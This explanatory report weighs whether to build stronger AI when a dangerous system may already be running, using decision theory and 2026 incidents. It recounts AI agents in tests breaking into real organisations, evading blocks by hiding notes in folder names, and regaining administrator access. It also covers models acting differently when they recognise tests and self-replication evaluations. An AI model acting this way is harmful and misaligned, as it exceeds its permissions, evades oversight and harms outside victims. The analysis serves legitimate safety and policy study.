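# Deciding whether to build more capable AI when a dangerous system may already exist

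## What is the decision, and who might face it?

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) usually ask whether the next system they build will be safe. This question is harder when they do not know whether a dangerous system is already running, because a more capable system might help contain the danger or become a second one. Economists have studied similar decisions under uncertainty in work on climate change and epidemics.

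Suppose a laboratory has used a model internally for two months. The model passed its tests before then, and it now writes much of the laboratory's code. Then a few engineers notice that the reasoning it writes out does not always match what it does. Nobody can establish whether the model is dangerous. Meanwhile, the laboratory has a stronger model ready to train. Some staff want to go ahead because the stronger model would be the best tool for examining the current one. Others want to stop because it would be built with the same methods as the current one.

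The case is invented, but it has a close real counterpart. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources to describe a dispute inside two leading American developers. The sources told her that many employees no longer believe their companies can safely release the newest internal models. Staff are debating whether to keep such models for internal use and whether to train new ones at all. The sources are anonymous, so outsiders cannot check how widespread the worry is. But an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", so the decision arises well before any release.

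In this report, a dangerous system is an AI system that, if left alone, has a substantial chance of causing a catastrophe, through its own actions or those of whoever runs it. The definition is deliberately broad. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, traces mass harm from dangerous capabilities to malicious people, to misaligned systems (those that pursue aims their makers did not intend) and to plain failure. A system becomes dangerous beyond some threshold of capability or deployment, but the position of that threshold is uncertain. Two probabilities matter from the start: the existence probability, p, which is the decision-maker's probability that a dangerous system is already running, and the added risk, r, which is the probability that the newly built system itself causes a catastrophe.

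Governments may also face the decision. They have wider powers than laboratories but usually know less about what is happening inside them. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise at RAND, an American policy research institute. Participants played a committee of the US National Security Council and had to recommend a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. According to Girven, who writes for the project, RAND's team ran 52 sessions in a year, drawn from nine crisis scenarios.

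### What "may already exist" can mean

The laboratory above worries about its own model, whose dangerous abilities or aims its tests may have missed. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that people often discover unexpected capabilities and propensities (what a system tends to do, as opposed to what it can do) only after a system is in use. Suppressed capabilities may be hard to bring out in a laboratory. Still, the developer has more power in this case than in any other, because it can examine the model and switch it off. But a suspect model may be helping to build its successor. A hidden flaw could then pass to the successor, and p and r would rise together. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, Anthropic now plans to wait 14 days after training a frontier model before using it to improve later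 ones. The company's stated aim is to slow self-improvement, but the wait also leaves a little time to find such a flaw.

Decision-makers have much less evidence about a rival's secret model. Mills's sources say that both companies hold unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, so a competitor's products are a poor guide to what it has. The danger may also come from what the rival intends to do, even if its model is obedient. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on another RAND exercise, about rivalry with China over artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. Players' advice depended on how much time they thought they had, which in turn depended on what each of them took AGI to be. Those who believed that AGI would give a decisive advantage to whoever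 got it first wanted a more aggressive response that would have cut short the government's normal procedures.

A third possibility is a system running outside anyone's control. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defines loss of control as a failure of human oversight to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* is more specific, requiring that the operator can no longer prevent, constrain or revert the outcome. In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into other organisations' systems (KTVU, *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*), but a break-in does not establish that a copy of the model kept running outside anyone's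 control.

The forum post *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* describes how such a copy might survive, using a scenario exercise held in Washington. The players caught an AI going rogue and shut it down across the world, but this took a few months, and by then it was hiding on a few computers. Most of the players agreed afterwards that the AI would probably have outmanoeuvred everyone else. The outcome reflects what the players believed, so it is no evidence of how likely the scenario is, but it does show why a successful shutdown need not reduce p to zero.

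Finally, the dangerous system may be one that millions of people use every day and whose danger is not yet apparent. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) has a category for risks that accumulate, including epistemic erosion (a society gets worse at telling what is true) and enfeeblement (people lose abilities they have handed over to machines). Nobody would be hiding anything, but switching the system off would be disruptive because so many people would depend on it. If its developer had published the model for anyone to download, the developer could not switch off every copy.

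A single figure for p can hide these differences. Suppose a developer estimates a 5% chance that its own model is dangerous, 5% for a rival's, 2% for a system at large and 10% for a widely used one. If the four are independent, the chance that at least one is dangerous is 1 − 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.90, or about 20%. Switching off its own model would lower that to 16%. The developer would need quite different measures to reduce the remaining risk.

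### The options

People easily put the choice as "build or wait". There are at least four things to do:

- Build the stronger system, perhaps as defensive AI, meaning AI built or used to find, block or disable a dangerous system.
- Hold, which means leaving the stronger system untrained for a set time or until some condition is satisfied.
- Investigate first. Somani and colleagues recommend better benchmarks, more sharing of information and the tracking of computing resources.
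- Strengthen defences that do not depend on a new model: security around existing models, containment plans, and rules for when to raise the alarm. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which a loss-of-control incident should set off an emergency response.

"Wait" describes only the second of these, and on its own it does not reduce any existing danger. A developer can combine it with the other two. Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and during that time it moved staff to safety and monitoring and fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026).

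An everyday example with illustrative numbers shows how much the missing options can matter. A household thinks there is a 10% chance that a pipe above the ceiling is leaking. If it is, the ceiling will eventually fall and cost $10,000. A plumber can replace the pipe for $600, but has a 5% chance of cracking another pipe and causing the same damage.

A household can compare its choices by expected cost, which is the sum of each possible cost multiplied by its probability. The same calculation with gains included gives an expected value. Leaving the pipe alone has an expected cost of $1,000 and replacing it has one of $1,100, so a household that considers only these two choices will leave it alone. But the household could also put a $150 tray under the pipe, which would limit the damage from a leak to $2,000, or hire a moisture meter for $100 and call the plumber only if the meter beeps.

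The meter's value depends on conditional probability, the probability of one thing given that another is known. Suppose the meter beeps for 80% of leaking pipes and 10% of pipes that don't leak. Among 1,000 such households, 100 have a leak and 900 do not. The meter beeps in 80 of the homes with a leak and 90 of those without, so the chance of a leak given a beep is 80 out of 170, or 47%. It stays silent in 20 homes with a leak and 810 without, so the chance of a leak given silence is 20 out of 830, or 2.4%.

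| Choice | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the pipe alone | 10% × $10,000 | $1,000 |
| Replace it now | $600 + 5% × $10,000 | $1,100 |
| Put a tray under it | $150 + 10% × $2,000 | $350 |
| Test, and replace after a beep | $100 + 17% × $1,100 + 2% × $10,000 | $487 |

Both of the neglected options cost less than half as much as the other two, but this depends on the chance of a leak. If that chance were 60%, immediate replacement would be the cheapest of the four. A household can recover from a fallen ceiling, which is one reason to be wary of applying this arithmetic directly to catastrophes.

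Somani and colleagues warn that models may operate differently in testing environments. This problem doesn't arise with the pipe, because a leak continues while the meter checks for it. The more problems a test misses, the weaker the evidence a clean result provides. If the meter caught only 20% of leaks, for example, a clean result would lower the chance of a leak from 10% to 9%.

### Triggered and occurred

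A catastrophe can be triggered well before it occurs, just as a leak can start perhaps months before the ceiling falls. *Catastrophes, delays, and learning* (Liski and Salanié, 2026) builds an economic theory on that delay. It compares the decision-maker to a skater who enjoys going further from the shore, though the ice gets thinner as she goes. The first crack represents the trigger. She may still turn back while the ice holds. The catastrophe occurs when the ice breaks, and the harm depends on how far she is from the shore at that point.

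The planner in Liski and Salanié's model can't tell whether a catastrophe has already been triggered, and learns of it only when it occurs. Their leading example is the Greenland ice sheet. Warming may have passed the point of catastrophic melting in the 1970s, or may reach it in the near future, and no one knows which. The planner can assume the catastrophe is on its way and prepare for it, or assume it isn't and focus on never triggering it. Both responses are sensible, but they rest on contradictory assumptions.

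For AI, the triggering is crossing the threshold with a dangerous system, and the occurrence is the arrival of the harm. Liski and Salanié do not write about AI, and their model differs from this problem in an important way. Once their catastrophe is triggered, it is certain to arrive eventually, and the planner can only reduce the damage. Anyone who wants to build a stronger AI for protection is counting on being able to stop the harm altogether.

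How much comfort a decision-maker should take from the absence of a catastrophe so far depends on the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe occurs, given that it has not occurred yet. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 households have a leaking pipe above the ceiling, and that a ceiling under a leak has a 20% chance of falling in any month in which it is still up. After a year, about 7 of those 100 ceilings remain, along with all 900 in the homes without a leak, so a household with an intact ceiling can lower its estimate of a leak from 10% to 0.8%. If the hazard rate were 1% a month, 89 of the 100 ceilings would remain and the estimate would only fall to 9%. Liski and Salanié's rule that "no news is good news" holds in both cases, but in the second the household learns very little. Nobody has measured the hazard rate of a hidden dangerous AI system, so a year without a catastrophe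 could be strong or very weak evidence that no such system exists.

### Two opposed intuitions

Some people think only a stronger AI system can protect us from a dangerous one. If a dangerous system is already at large or in a rival's hands, a careful developer does not remove it by stopping work. Somani and colleagues say firewalls and malware detection are essential but may not be enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), expects well-directed AI to be "among our best tools" against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. Two months earlier, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that refusing to build would deprive people of AI's benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers, though he also called building too fast reckless. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls it imperative to keep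 building smarter AI and counts defence against cyber threats among the benefits, but it also asks for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

Others answer that developers should not respond to one possible danger by creating another. If the dangerous system does not exist, a system built to fight it brings its own risk and protects against nothing. A laboratory that cannot show that its current model is safe also has little reason to expect the same methods to show that a stronger one is. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by a serious attempt to negotiate an international slowdown.

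Amodei and Lifland disagree mostly about how fast safety can improve. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and that a full stop is neither feasible nor desirable. But he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. Lifland thinks making the risks that small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China would allow without an agreement. Lifland would still resume development if negotiations failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race, though as slowly as possible without losing to China.

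## How could anyone tell whether a dangerous system is already running?

Neither Amodei nor Lifland has a reliable figure for p, the probability that a dangerous system is already running. Nobody can observe p directly, so a decision-maker has to start with a guess and revise it in light of evidence such as test results, break-ins or months without a catastrophe.

Evidence changes p only if a dangerous system would produce it more or less often than a harmless one. The likelihood ratio is the frequency for a dangerous system divided by the frequency for a harmless one. It is easiest to use with odds, because multiplying the current odds by the ratio gives the new odds. A probability of 20%, for example, is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. If the ratio is 1, p doesn't change.

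### What a passed test is worth

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its model is dangerous, and it runs a test that harmless models pass 95% of the time. Among 1,000 such models, 200 are dangerous and 800 are harmless, and 760 of the harmless ones pass. If dangerous models pass half the time, 100 of them also pass, so the chance that a model that passes is dangerous is 100 out of 860, or about 12%. If dangerous models pass 90% of the time, that chance is 180 out of 940, or about 19%, so the developer learns almost nothing from a pass.

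A failure is also weaker evidence when a test catches fewer dangerous models. A failure raises p from 20% to 71% on the test that catches half of them, but only to 33% on the test that catches a tenth, because most of that test's failures come from harmless models. Staff who have seen several false alarms may then dismiss a real alarm.

More tests help if their results are independent. Five independent passes would lower p to about 1% if dangerous models pass each test half the time, and to about 16% if they pass 90% of the time. But independence is hard to achieve, because a model that can recognize one test can probably recognize the other four. Five passes are then only slightly stronger evidence than one.

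Developers now have good reason to worry that a model may behave well partly because it recognizes a test. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) reports joint work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception. The researchers trained two OpenAI models to reason about written rules against deception before acting. The rate of covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from a user, fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. However, the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test. When the researchers altered that reasoning, covert actions became rarer if the model believed it was in a test and more common if it did not. The researchers therefore could not rule out that test recognition explained part of the improvement.

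Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* (2026) describes a later case, in which Apollo found no serious misalignment in its early testing of that model. But the model often remarked that it was probably being tested, so Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. In the terms used above, Apollo judged the likelihood ratio of a pass to be close to 1.

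A dangerous model can weaken the evidence from tests this much without recognising every test. Suppose it recognises 80% of tests and passes all of them, and passes half of the tests it doesn't recognise. Its overall pass rate is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 90%, the same rate that left p at 19%.

Models also make the opposite mistake and take real systems for part of a test. In a security test in May 2026, Google's Gemini accessed three real websites. Business Standard's *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known autonomous breakout by Google's AI* (2026) quotes a Google executive as saying that the model took them to be part of the exercise. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) describes a Claude model that realised partway through a similar test that its target was real, and stopped. So a developer can't assume that behaviour seen in tests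 will occur only in tests.

The most important figure here is how often dangerous models pass safety tests, and nobody has measured it. A developer can train a model with a deliberate flaw and see how often testers find it. That gives some idea of how good the testers are, but a planted flaw may be much easier to find than one that arose by accident in training.

### What silence is worth

The same formula applies to the ceilings that had not yet fallen and to the absence of an AI catastrophe. Let p0 be the probability at the start that a dangerous system exists, and λ the hazard rate if one does, which we assume for now is constant.

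Divide a period t into n short steps. The chance of getting through one step without a catastrophe is about 1 − λt/n, and the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − λt/n)^n. As the steps become shorter, this approaches e^(−λt). If no dangerous system exists, the chance of no catastrophe from one is simply 1. A quiet period can therefore come about in two ways: the system exists and has not caused a catastrophe yet, which has probability p0·e^(−λt), or it does not exist, which has probability 1 − p0. The updated probability is the share that the existing system contributes to the total:

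p(t) = p0·e^(−λt) / (p0·e^(−λt) + 1 − p0)

A hazard rate of 0.5 a year means a 39% chance of catastrophe within the first year if the system exists. A rate of 0.1 means a chance of a little under 10%. Starting from 20%, the formula gives these illustrative results:

| Time without a catastrophe | p if λ is 0.5 a year | p if λ is 0.1 a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% |
| 1 year | 13% | 18% |
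| 3 years | 5% | 16% |
| 10 years | 0.2% | 8% |

Liski and Salanié's legacy of the past is a probability of the same kind, for catastrophes that past actions may have triggered.

In practice a decision-maker does not know λ. Suppose it starts out thinking the two rates in the table are equally likely. After one quiet year, p is about 16%, and the decision-maker should think it 60% likely that a dangerous system, if there is one, has the lower rate. After ten quiet years, p is 4.5%, and almost all of that is the probability of a system with the lower rate. A long quiet period is therefore much stronger evidence against systems that would have acted quickly than against slower ones.

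The constant hazard rate is also an assumption, and it can overstate how reassuring a quiet period is. A system that waits until it has more computing power, or until people depend on it more, might have a hazard rate of almost zero at first and a high one later. If so, a quiet first year leaves p at about 20%. The same is true of a system that a rival is holding back for a crisis.

A dangerous system might leave smaller signs before it causes a catastrophe, such as stolen passwords or unexplained use of computers. The same formula applies to these signs if the rate at which they appear is added to λ, but a sign counts only once somebody has noticed it. Suppose, leaving the hazard rate aside, that a dangerous system would break into someone's network twice a year on average. If victims noticed at once, a year without news of a break-in would lower p from 20% to about 3%. If they took six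 months to notice each break-in, the same year would give evidence only about its first six months, and p would fall to about 8%.

### How long the 2026 incidents went unnoticed

The 2026 break-ins are the best available data on how long unauthorised AI activity can go unnoticed, though none of them is evidence that any system could cause a global catastrophe. The public often found out long after the developer did.

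| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack (OpenAI) | 8–13 July | 20 July | 16 July (by the victim), 21 July (by OpenAI) |
| Medicare statistics portal (OpenAI) | 19 June | By 12 August | 24 September |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | 24 July | 30 July |
| Three companies (Google) | May | Late July | 18 September |
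| Indian organisations (several developers) | No date given | No date given | 15 October |

The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, came to light fastest because the victim noticed it. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models with some safeguards switched off. Agents running on those models found a flaw in a service that supplied them with software packages, and used the flaw to reach the internet from 8 July. They broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July, looking for material that would help them solve their test tasks.

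Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. It had found the intrusion that week, partly by using language models to sort through security alerts, and could tell that autonomous agents were responsible but did not know whose they were. On 17 July OpenAI, as an ordinary customer, asked Hugging Face whether the breach affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm about agents' activity inside its own network, and the next day its investigators connected that activity to the Hugging Face breach.

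OpenAI had received earlier warnings. By 26 May, agents had turned the package service into a message board and used another flaw in it to get online. An internal team noticed some of this around that time. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged agents probing the research network. Responders traced the activity to the hacking test, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after the service had crashed, responders found that agents had gained administrator access. They took the service offline and blocked the routes they knew about, but the incident response leaders did not understand why the message board mattered. Testing resumed on 7 July. By the next day, agents had built a new message board by hiding notes in folder names, and were online again.

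OpenAI's alarms worked, but its staff had no reason to think a strange result in a hacking test was a sign of anything worse. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to a faster response. It commissioned an outside analysis from METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, so the history of missed warnings comes largely from OpenAI itself.

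In the other cases no alarm seems to have gone off, and the developers learned of the break-ins because someone went looking. Anthropic began reviewing its records on 23 July, after OpenAI's disclosure showed it what to look for, and had found all three incidents by the next day. They involved six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, notes that the earliest incident happened in April, so the evidence had been in Anthropic's files for about three months.

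Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes Anthropic's incidents to a misunderstanding with its testing partner, Irregular, that left the test environment connected to the internet. Google's incident also came from Irregular's tests. In one case, Irregular had asked Gemini to get information from a fictional company that had the same name as a real one, and the model guessed a password to the real company's service. Irregular told the developers concerned in late July, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*.

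The public heard about Google's case about seven weeks after that, and only because a newspaper reported it. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google had felt the hacks did not require public disclosure. The delay was therefore about four months for anyone outside Google, although Google itself knew after two or three.

The Medicare breach was followed by delays at every stage. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacked into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review that covered billions of agent runs. OpenAI did not tell the agency that runs Medicare until 10 September, when it emailed an inbox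 for tip-offs from the public. The agency's staff first saw the email the following afternoon and took several more days to confirm the weakness. The Prime Minister's office heard nine days after the email was sent. Australia made the breach public on 24 September, 97 days after it happened.

Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the deputy prime minister calling the impact of the intrusion "relatively minor", and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. But the government's own systems had missed it, and *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that Australia's investigation would also look into why.

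On 15 October CERT-In, the Indian government's cybersecurity agency, announced that AI agents had reached the live systems of several Indian organisations during research and testing, and had read personal and confidential data. Aryan writes in *AI agents accessed Indian systems, sensitive data without consent* that none of the organisations had detected the access. CERT-In knew of it because AI companies had volunteered the information. iAfrica's *India Says AI Agents From Multiple Providers Accessed Personal and Confidential Data* adds that the three organisations in Anthropic's case had not noticed anything either, and that governments are left relying on the companies whose agents cause the breaches.

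The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) reports that in December Perplexity, an AI search company, blocked an autonomous agent that was trying to obtain credentials for the company's cloud computing accounts. Two other companies lost cloud credentials in related attacks.

These delays are not a reliable guide to the typical delay, because the sample leaves out break-ins that no one has noticed yet, and those have the longest delays. The cases also come mostly from tests in which the developer kept full records. If a system were running on someone else's computers, its developer would have no such records to search.

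The incidents are weak evidence that a dangerous system exists. The agents in these tests were trying to finish assigned tasks, and Anthropic stresses that its models never tried to copy themselves out or escape. Google says Gemini stopped in all three instances. Models that pose no threat of catastrophe evidently break into computer systems too, so another break-in would be weaker evidence of a dangerous system than it would have been a few years ago. The incidents give a stronger reason to discount a lack of reports. An intrusion can go unnoticed by its victim and take two or three months to come to the developer's attention, so three months without a reported intrusion should hardly change anyone's p.

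### Whether a system could survive on its own

The abilities of existing models are also evidence about whether a system is running outside anyone's control. Such a system would need to copy itself to new computers, pay for or steal computing power, and keep running while people tried to remove it. If no existing model can do these things, a rogue copy is unlikely to be running anywhere, even undetected.

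The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, built a set of evaluations for these abilities called *RepliBench* (Black, Stickland and colleagues, 2025). *RepliBench* divides self-replication into four parts: obtaining resources, getting hold of the model's own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), installing a copy on new hardware, and keeping it running there. It has 20 families of tasks. The best model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 of the 20 in their hardest versions.

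The models could rent cloud computers, write programs that spread themselves, and copy out weights that had only simple protection. They had trouble passing identity checks at cloud companies and banks, and setting up copies that would last. The researchers concluded that the models of the time posed no credible threat of self-replication but were improving quickly.

The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, found that success on its self-replication evaluations had risen from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025. The institute still thought an attempt under real conditions was unlikely to succeed. Developers have released much stronger models since then, so those results no longer justify confidence that a model at large would quickly fail. A low score is also weaker evidence of inability if the model can recognise the test and has some reason to do badly on it.

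The Hugging Face attack involved some of the same skills. The agents found usable credentials, kept files and stolen data in an outside account, and created administrator accounts for themselves, 22 of which OpenAI's responders later removed. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found signing keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. No hidden program had to stay active for this to happen. But the models were running on OpenAI's computers, so the company could stop them by ending the tests.

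Even then, OpenAI missed a copy for several days, although it controlled the hardware and was looking hard for copies. Staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down all work with the model family most involved. OpenAI later found one more version of the model, with little traffic, and shut it down on 29 July.

### Whose system is it?

A government that detects a large cyberattack still has to work out whether it came from a rogue AI, a hostile state or a criminal group, which call for quite different responses.

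RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise began after a cyberattack had hit vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure across the United States and killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Smith and colleagues report that the players' advice depended on whom they blamed. Those who suspected China saw an act of war and wanted to prepare for a Chinese move against Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, players would have liked China in a broad coalition. If the attacker was a rogue AI agent, they thought the United States needed China's rapid help to lock down networks. The players could not see how to pursue these policies together, and they did not learn that rogue agents were responsible until a week later in the scenario.

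The exercise is better evidence of how much advice can depend on attribution than of how hard it would be to identify a real attacker. Advice depended on attribution in all four runs, with different players each time. But the organisers deliberately withheld the attacker's identity in the opening turn, so no amount of skill could have revealed it. Only 17 of the 50 players across the four runs were current or former members of the US government, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

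The players thought some measures made sense regardless of who was responsible. They would have strengthened the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications and isolated data centres that might be compromised. They also wanted plans for disabling dangerous robots and vehicles. A decision-maker with a poor estimate of p can take such steps before getting a better one.

The attack on Hugging Face is a real case to compare with the exercise. Hugging Face took a few days to establish that agents had attacked it, and four more to learn whose they were. The companies identified the source after OpenAI's investigators found stolen credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials and found the address of an OpenAI server in its own records. Either company would have struggled to identify the source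 alone. Both also had strong reasons to cooperate, which a rival laboratory or a foreign government might not have.

### What a developer's own progress suggests about its rivals

A developer that cannot inspect its rivals' systems can get some idea of their abilities by examining its own. Leading developers use similar chips and methods and hire from the same pool of people, so an ability that one develops is probably within reach of the others. In Irregular's tests, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all got into real systems within a few months of each other. The similarity is partly due to the faulty test set-up they shared, but all of the models had the skills to exploit it.

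The effect on p can be large. Suppose a developer gives a 5% chance that its rival has a system beyond the threshold, and thinks the rival is equally likely to be ahead or behind. If the developer then discovers that its own model has crossed the threshold, it should raise that 5% to about 50%, the chance that the rival crossed it first. If it had thought the rival had only a 20% chance of being ahead, the new figure would be 20%. Both figures assume that the discovery doesn't change the developer's view of who is ahead. If the discovery followed a sudden breakthrough of its own, the developer might reasonably think the rival less likely to be ahead, which would lower both figures.

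If a leading developer has tried hard to build a dangerous ability into a test model and failed, that is some evidence that its rivals lack the ability too. The evidence is weaker if rivals may have more computing power or a secret method.

This link between laboratories complicates any overall estimate of p. The earlier estimate of a 20% chance that at least one of four possible systems is dangerous treated them as independent. If shared methods make them all dangerous or all harmless, that chance is lower than 20%, but finding one dangerous system should sharply raise the estimate for the others.

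This kind of inference matters most for models that a developer keeps to itself. The model that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack was an internal prototype about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, the released model tested alongside it. OpenAI had trained the prototype to be persistent and to work with other agents. Only a few staff used it, and the company never meant to release it. Before July, a rival's main reason to suspect that such a model existed would have been that the rival could build one itself.

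## When does one possible danger justify creating another?

A developer that has estimated p, even roughly, still has to compare the danger it suspects with the danger it would add by building a stronger system. In the simplest version of the problem, it decides once whether to build and cannot change that decision later.

The comparison requires two more probabilities. Let h be the chance that an existing dangerous system causes a catastrophe if nobody builds the stronger one, and h' the same chance if somebody does. If the stronger system can find and disable the dangerous one, h' is lower than h. Nobody has measured either probability, so the examples here use invented values of 50% for h and 20% for h'.

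### The break-even condition

Suppose 1,000 developers each put p at 10% and are right on average, so that 100 of them face a dangerous system. If none of them builds, the existing systems cause 50 catastrophes. If they all build, the existing systems cause 20. Building therefore prevents 30 catastrophes, and it is worthwhile if the new systems cause fewer than 30 among the remaining 980 developers. The limit on r is 30 out of 980, or about 3%.

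The same reasoning works for any figures. This table gives the chance of survival, meaning the chance that no catastrophe comes from either system:

| Choice | If a dangerous system exists | If none exists | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 1 − h | 1 | 1 − ph |
| Build | (1 − r)(1 − h') | 1 − r | (1 − r)(1 − ph') |

Building is better if (1 − r)(1 − ph') is greater than 1 − ph, which rearranges to:

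r < p(h − h') / (1 − ph')

The top of the fraction is the risk that building removes. The bottom is the chance of surviving the existing danger once the new system is there. With h at 50%, the limit on r depends on p and h' as follows:

| p | Limit on r if h' is 0 | Limit on r if h' is 20% | Limit on r if h' is 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 5% | 3% | 1% |
| 20% | 10% | 6% | 2% |
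| 50% | 25% | 17% | 6% |

The existing danger poses a risk of ph, and even a perfect defence is not worth adding more risk than that. A developer that thinks p is 1% would therefore need to be almost sure that its new system was safe. If r is 5% and h' is 20%, p has to be above 16% before building makes sense. If the new system would not lower h at all, building it does not make sense, however small r is.

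The p in this formula should cover only the dangers that the new system could help against. The first section's example had a 20% chance that at least one of four possible systems was dangerous, but only a 2% chance that one was at large. If the new AI would help only against a system at large, the limit on r is about 0.6%. Using the 20% figure would wrongly raise that limit to 6%.

The formula also treats all catastrophes as equally bad. If instead the existing system might kill a million people and the new one ten million, the limit would fall from 3% to about 0.3%. But if the new system's benefits led people to value life with it 1% more than life without it, the limit would rise from 3% to 4%.

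### Two arguments that avoid the arithmetic

Some people prefer to decide without estimating the risks. One argument for building is that we need our own system if a dangerous one already exists, and ours does no harm if none does. A similar argument for holding off is that it is already too late if a dangerous system exists, and if none does, we would be creating the danger.

Both are arguments from dominance. One action dominates another if it is at least as good in every possible state of the world and better in at least one (Dominitz and Manski, 2025, *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*). Almost everyone who studies decisions agrees that nobody should choose a dominated action. If either argument were sound, the developer could ignore p.

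Suppose r is 5%. If a dangerous system exists, holding gives a 50% chance of survival and building gives 0.95 × 0.8, or 76%. If none exists, holding gives 100% and building gives 95%. Neither choice is better in both cases.

The argument for building leaves out r, so it would be sound only if the new system could never cause a catastrophe. The argument for holding assumes that h' equals h, meaning that a stronger system makes no difference to an existing danger. That might be true, but it is a claim about what AI can do and needs its own evidence. "Too late" can also mean that some harm is unavoidable but can still be reduced, as in Liski and Salanié's model.

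Dominitz and Manski quote a textbook by the statistician Thomas Ferguson, who wrote that "situations in which a best decision rule exists are rare and uninteresting". Usually no action dominates, because the best one differs from one state to another, so the decision-maker has to weigh an action's results in some states against its results in others.

### When the two dangers are connected

The break-even formula assumes that r is the same whether or not a dangerous system exists. That is doubtful if the dangerous system might corrupt the new one, for example by writing some of its code.

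If the chance that a dangerous system already exists (p) is 10% and the chance that the new system causes a catastrophe (r) is 2%, building gives a 96% chance of survival and holding gives 95%, so building is slightly better. The result changes if r is still 2% when no dangerous system exists but 40% when one does. Of 1,000 developers who build, 900 face no dangerous system, and 882 of those survive. Of the other 100, 60 avoid a catastrophe from the new system, and 48 of those also avoid one from the old system. In total, 930 survive, so building now gives a 93% chance of survival and holding is better at 95%.

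The 100 developers who face a dangerous system would have done better by holding, because 50 of them would have survived. The new system does harm even in the case that was supposed to justify it, so building would be the wrong choice however high p was. With these figures, that happens once r passes 37.5% in the presence of a dangerous system. When p is 10%, building stops being worthwhile at an r of 15%.

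A developer could easily miss this. If it estimates r from experience with models it trusts, it gets a figure like the 2%. It also needs to know how safe the new model would be if something had interfered with its training, and ordinary experience is a poor guide to that.

### Finding out first

When the risks are independent, with p at 10% and r at 5%, the chance of survival is 95% with holding and 93% with building. A developer that had to choose today should therefore hold. But if it could first find out for certain whether a dangerous system exists, it would hold in the 900 cases out of 1,000 where none does, and all 900 would survive. In the other 100 it would build, and 76 would survive instead of 50. The overall chance of survival would be 97.6%.

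The value of information is how much better the best choice is with the answer than without it. Here it is 2.6 percentage points, and it comes entirely from being able to build only when building helps.

No real investigation is that good. Suppose it raises an alarm in half of the cases where a dangerous system exists and in 5% of the cases where none does. After an alarm, p rises to 53% and the developer should build. If there is no alarm, p falls to about 6% and the developer should hold off. The investigation raises the overall chance of survival by 1.1 percentage points, to 96.1%.

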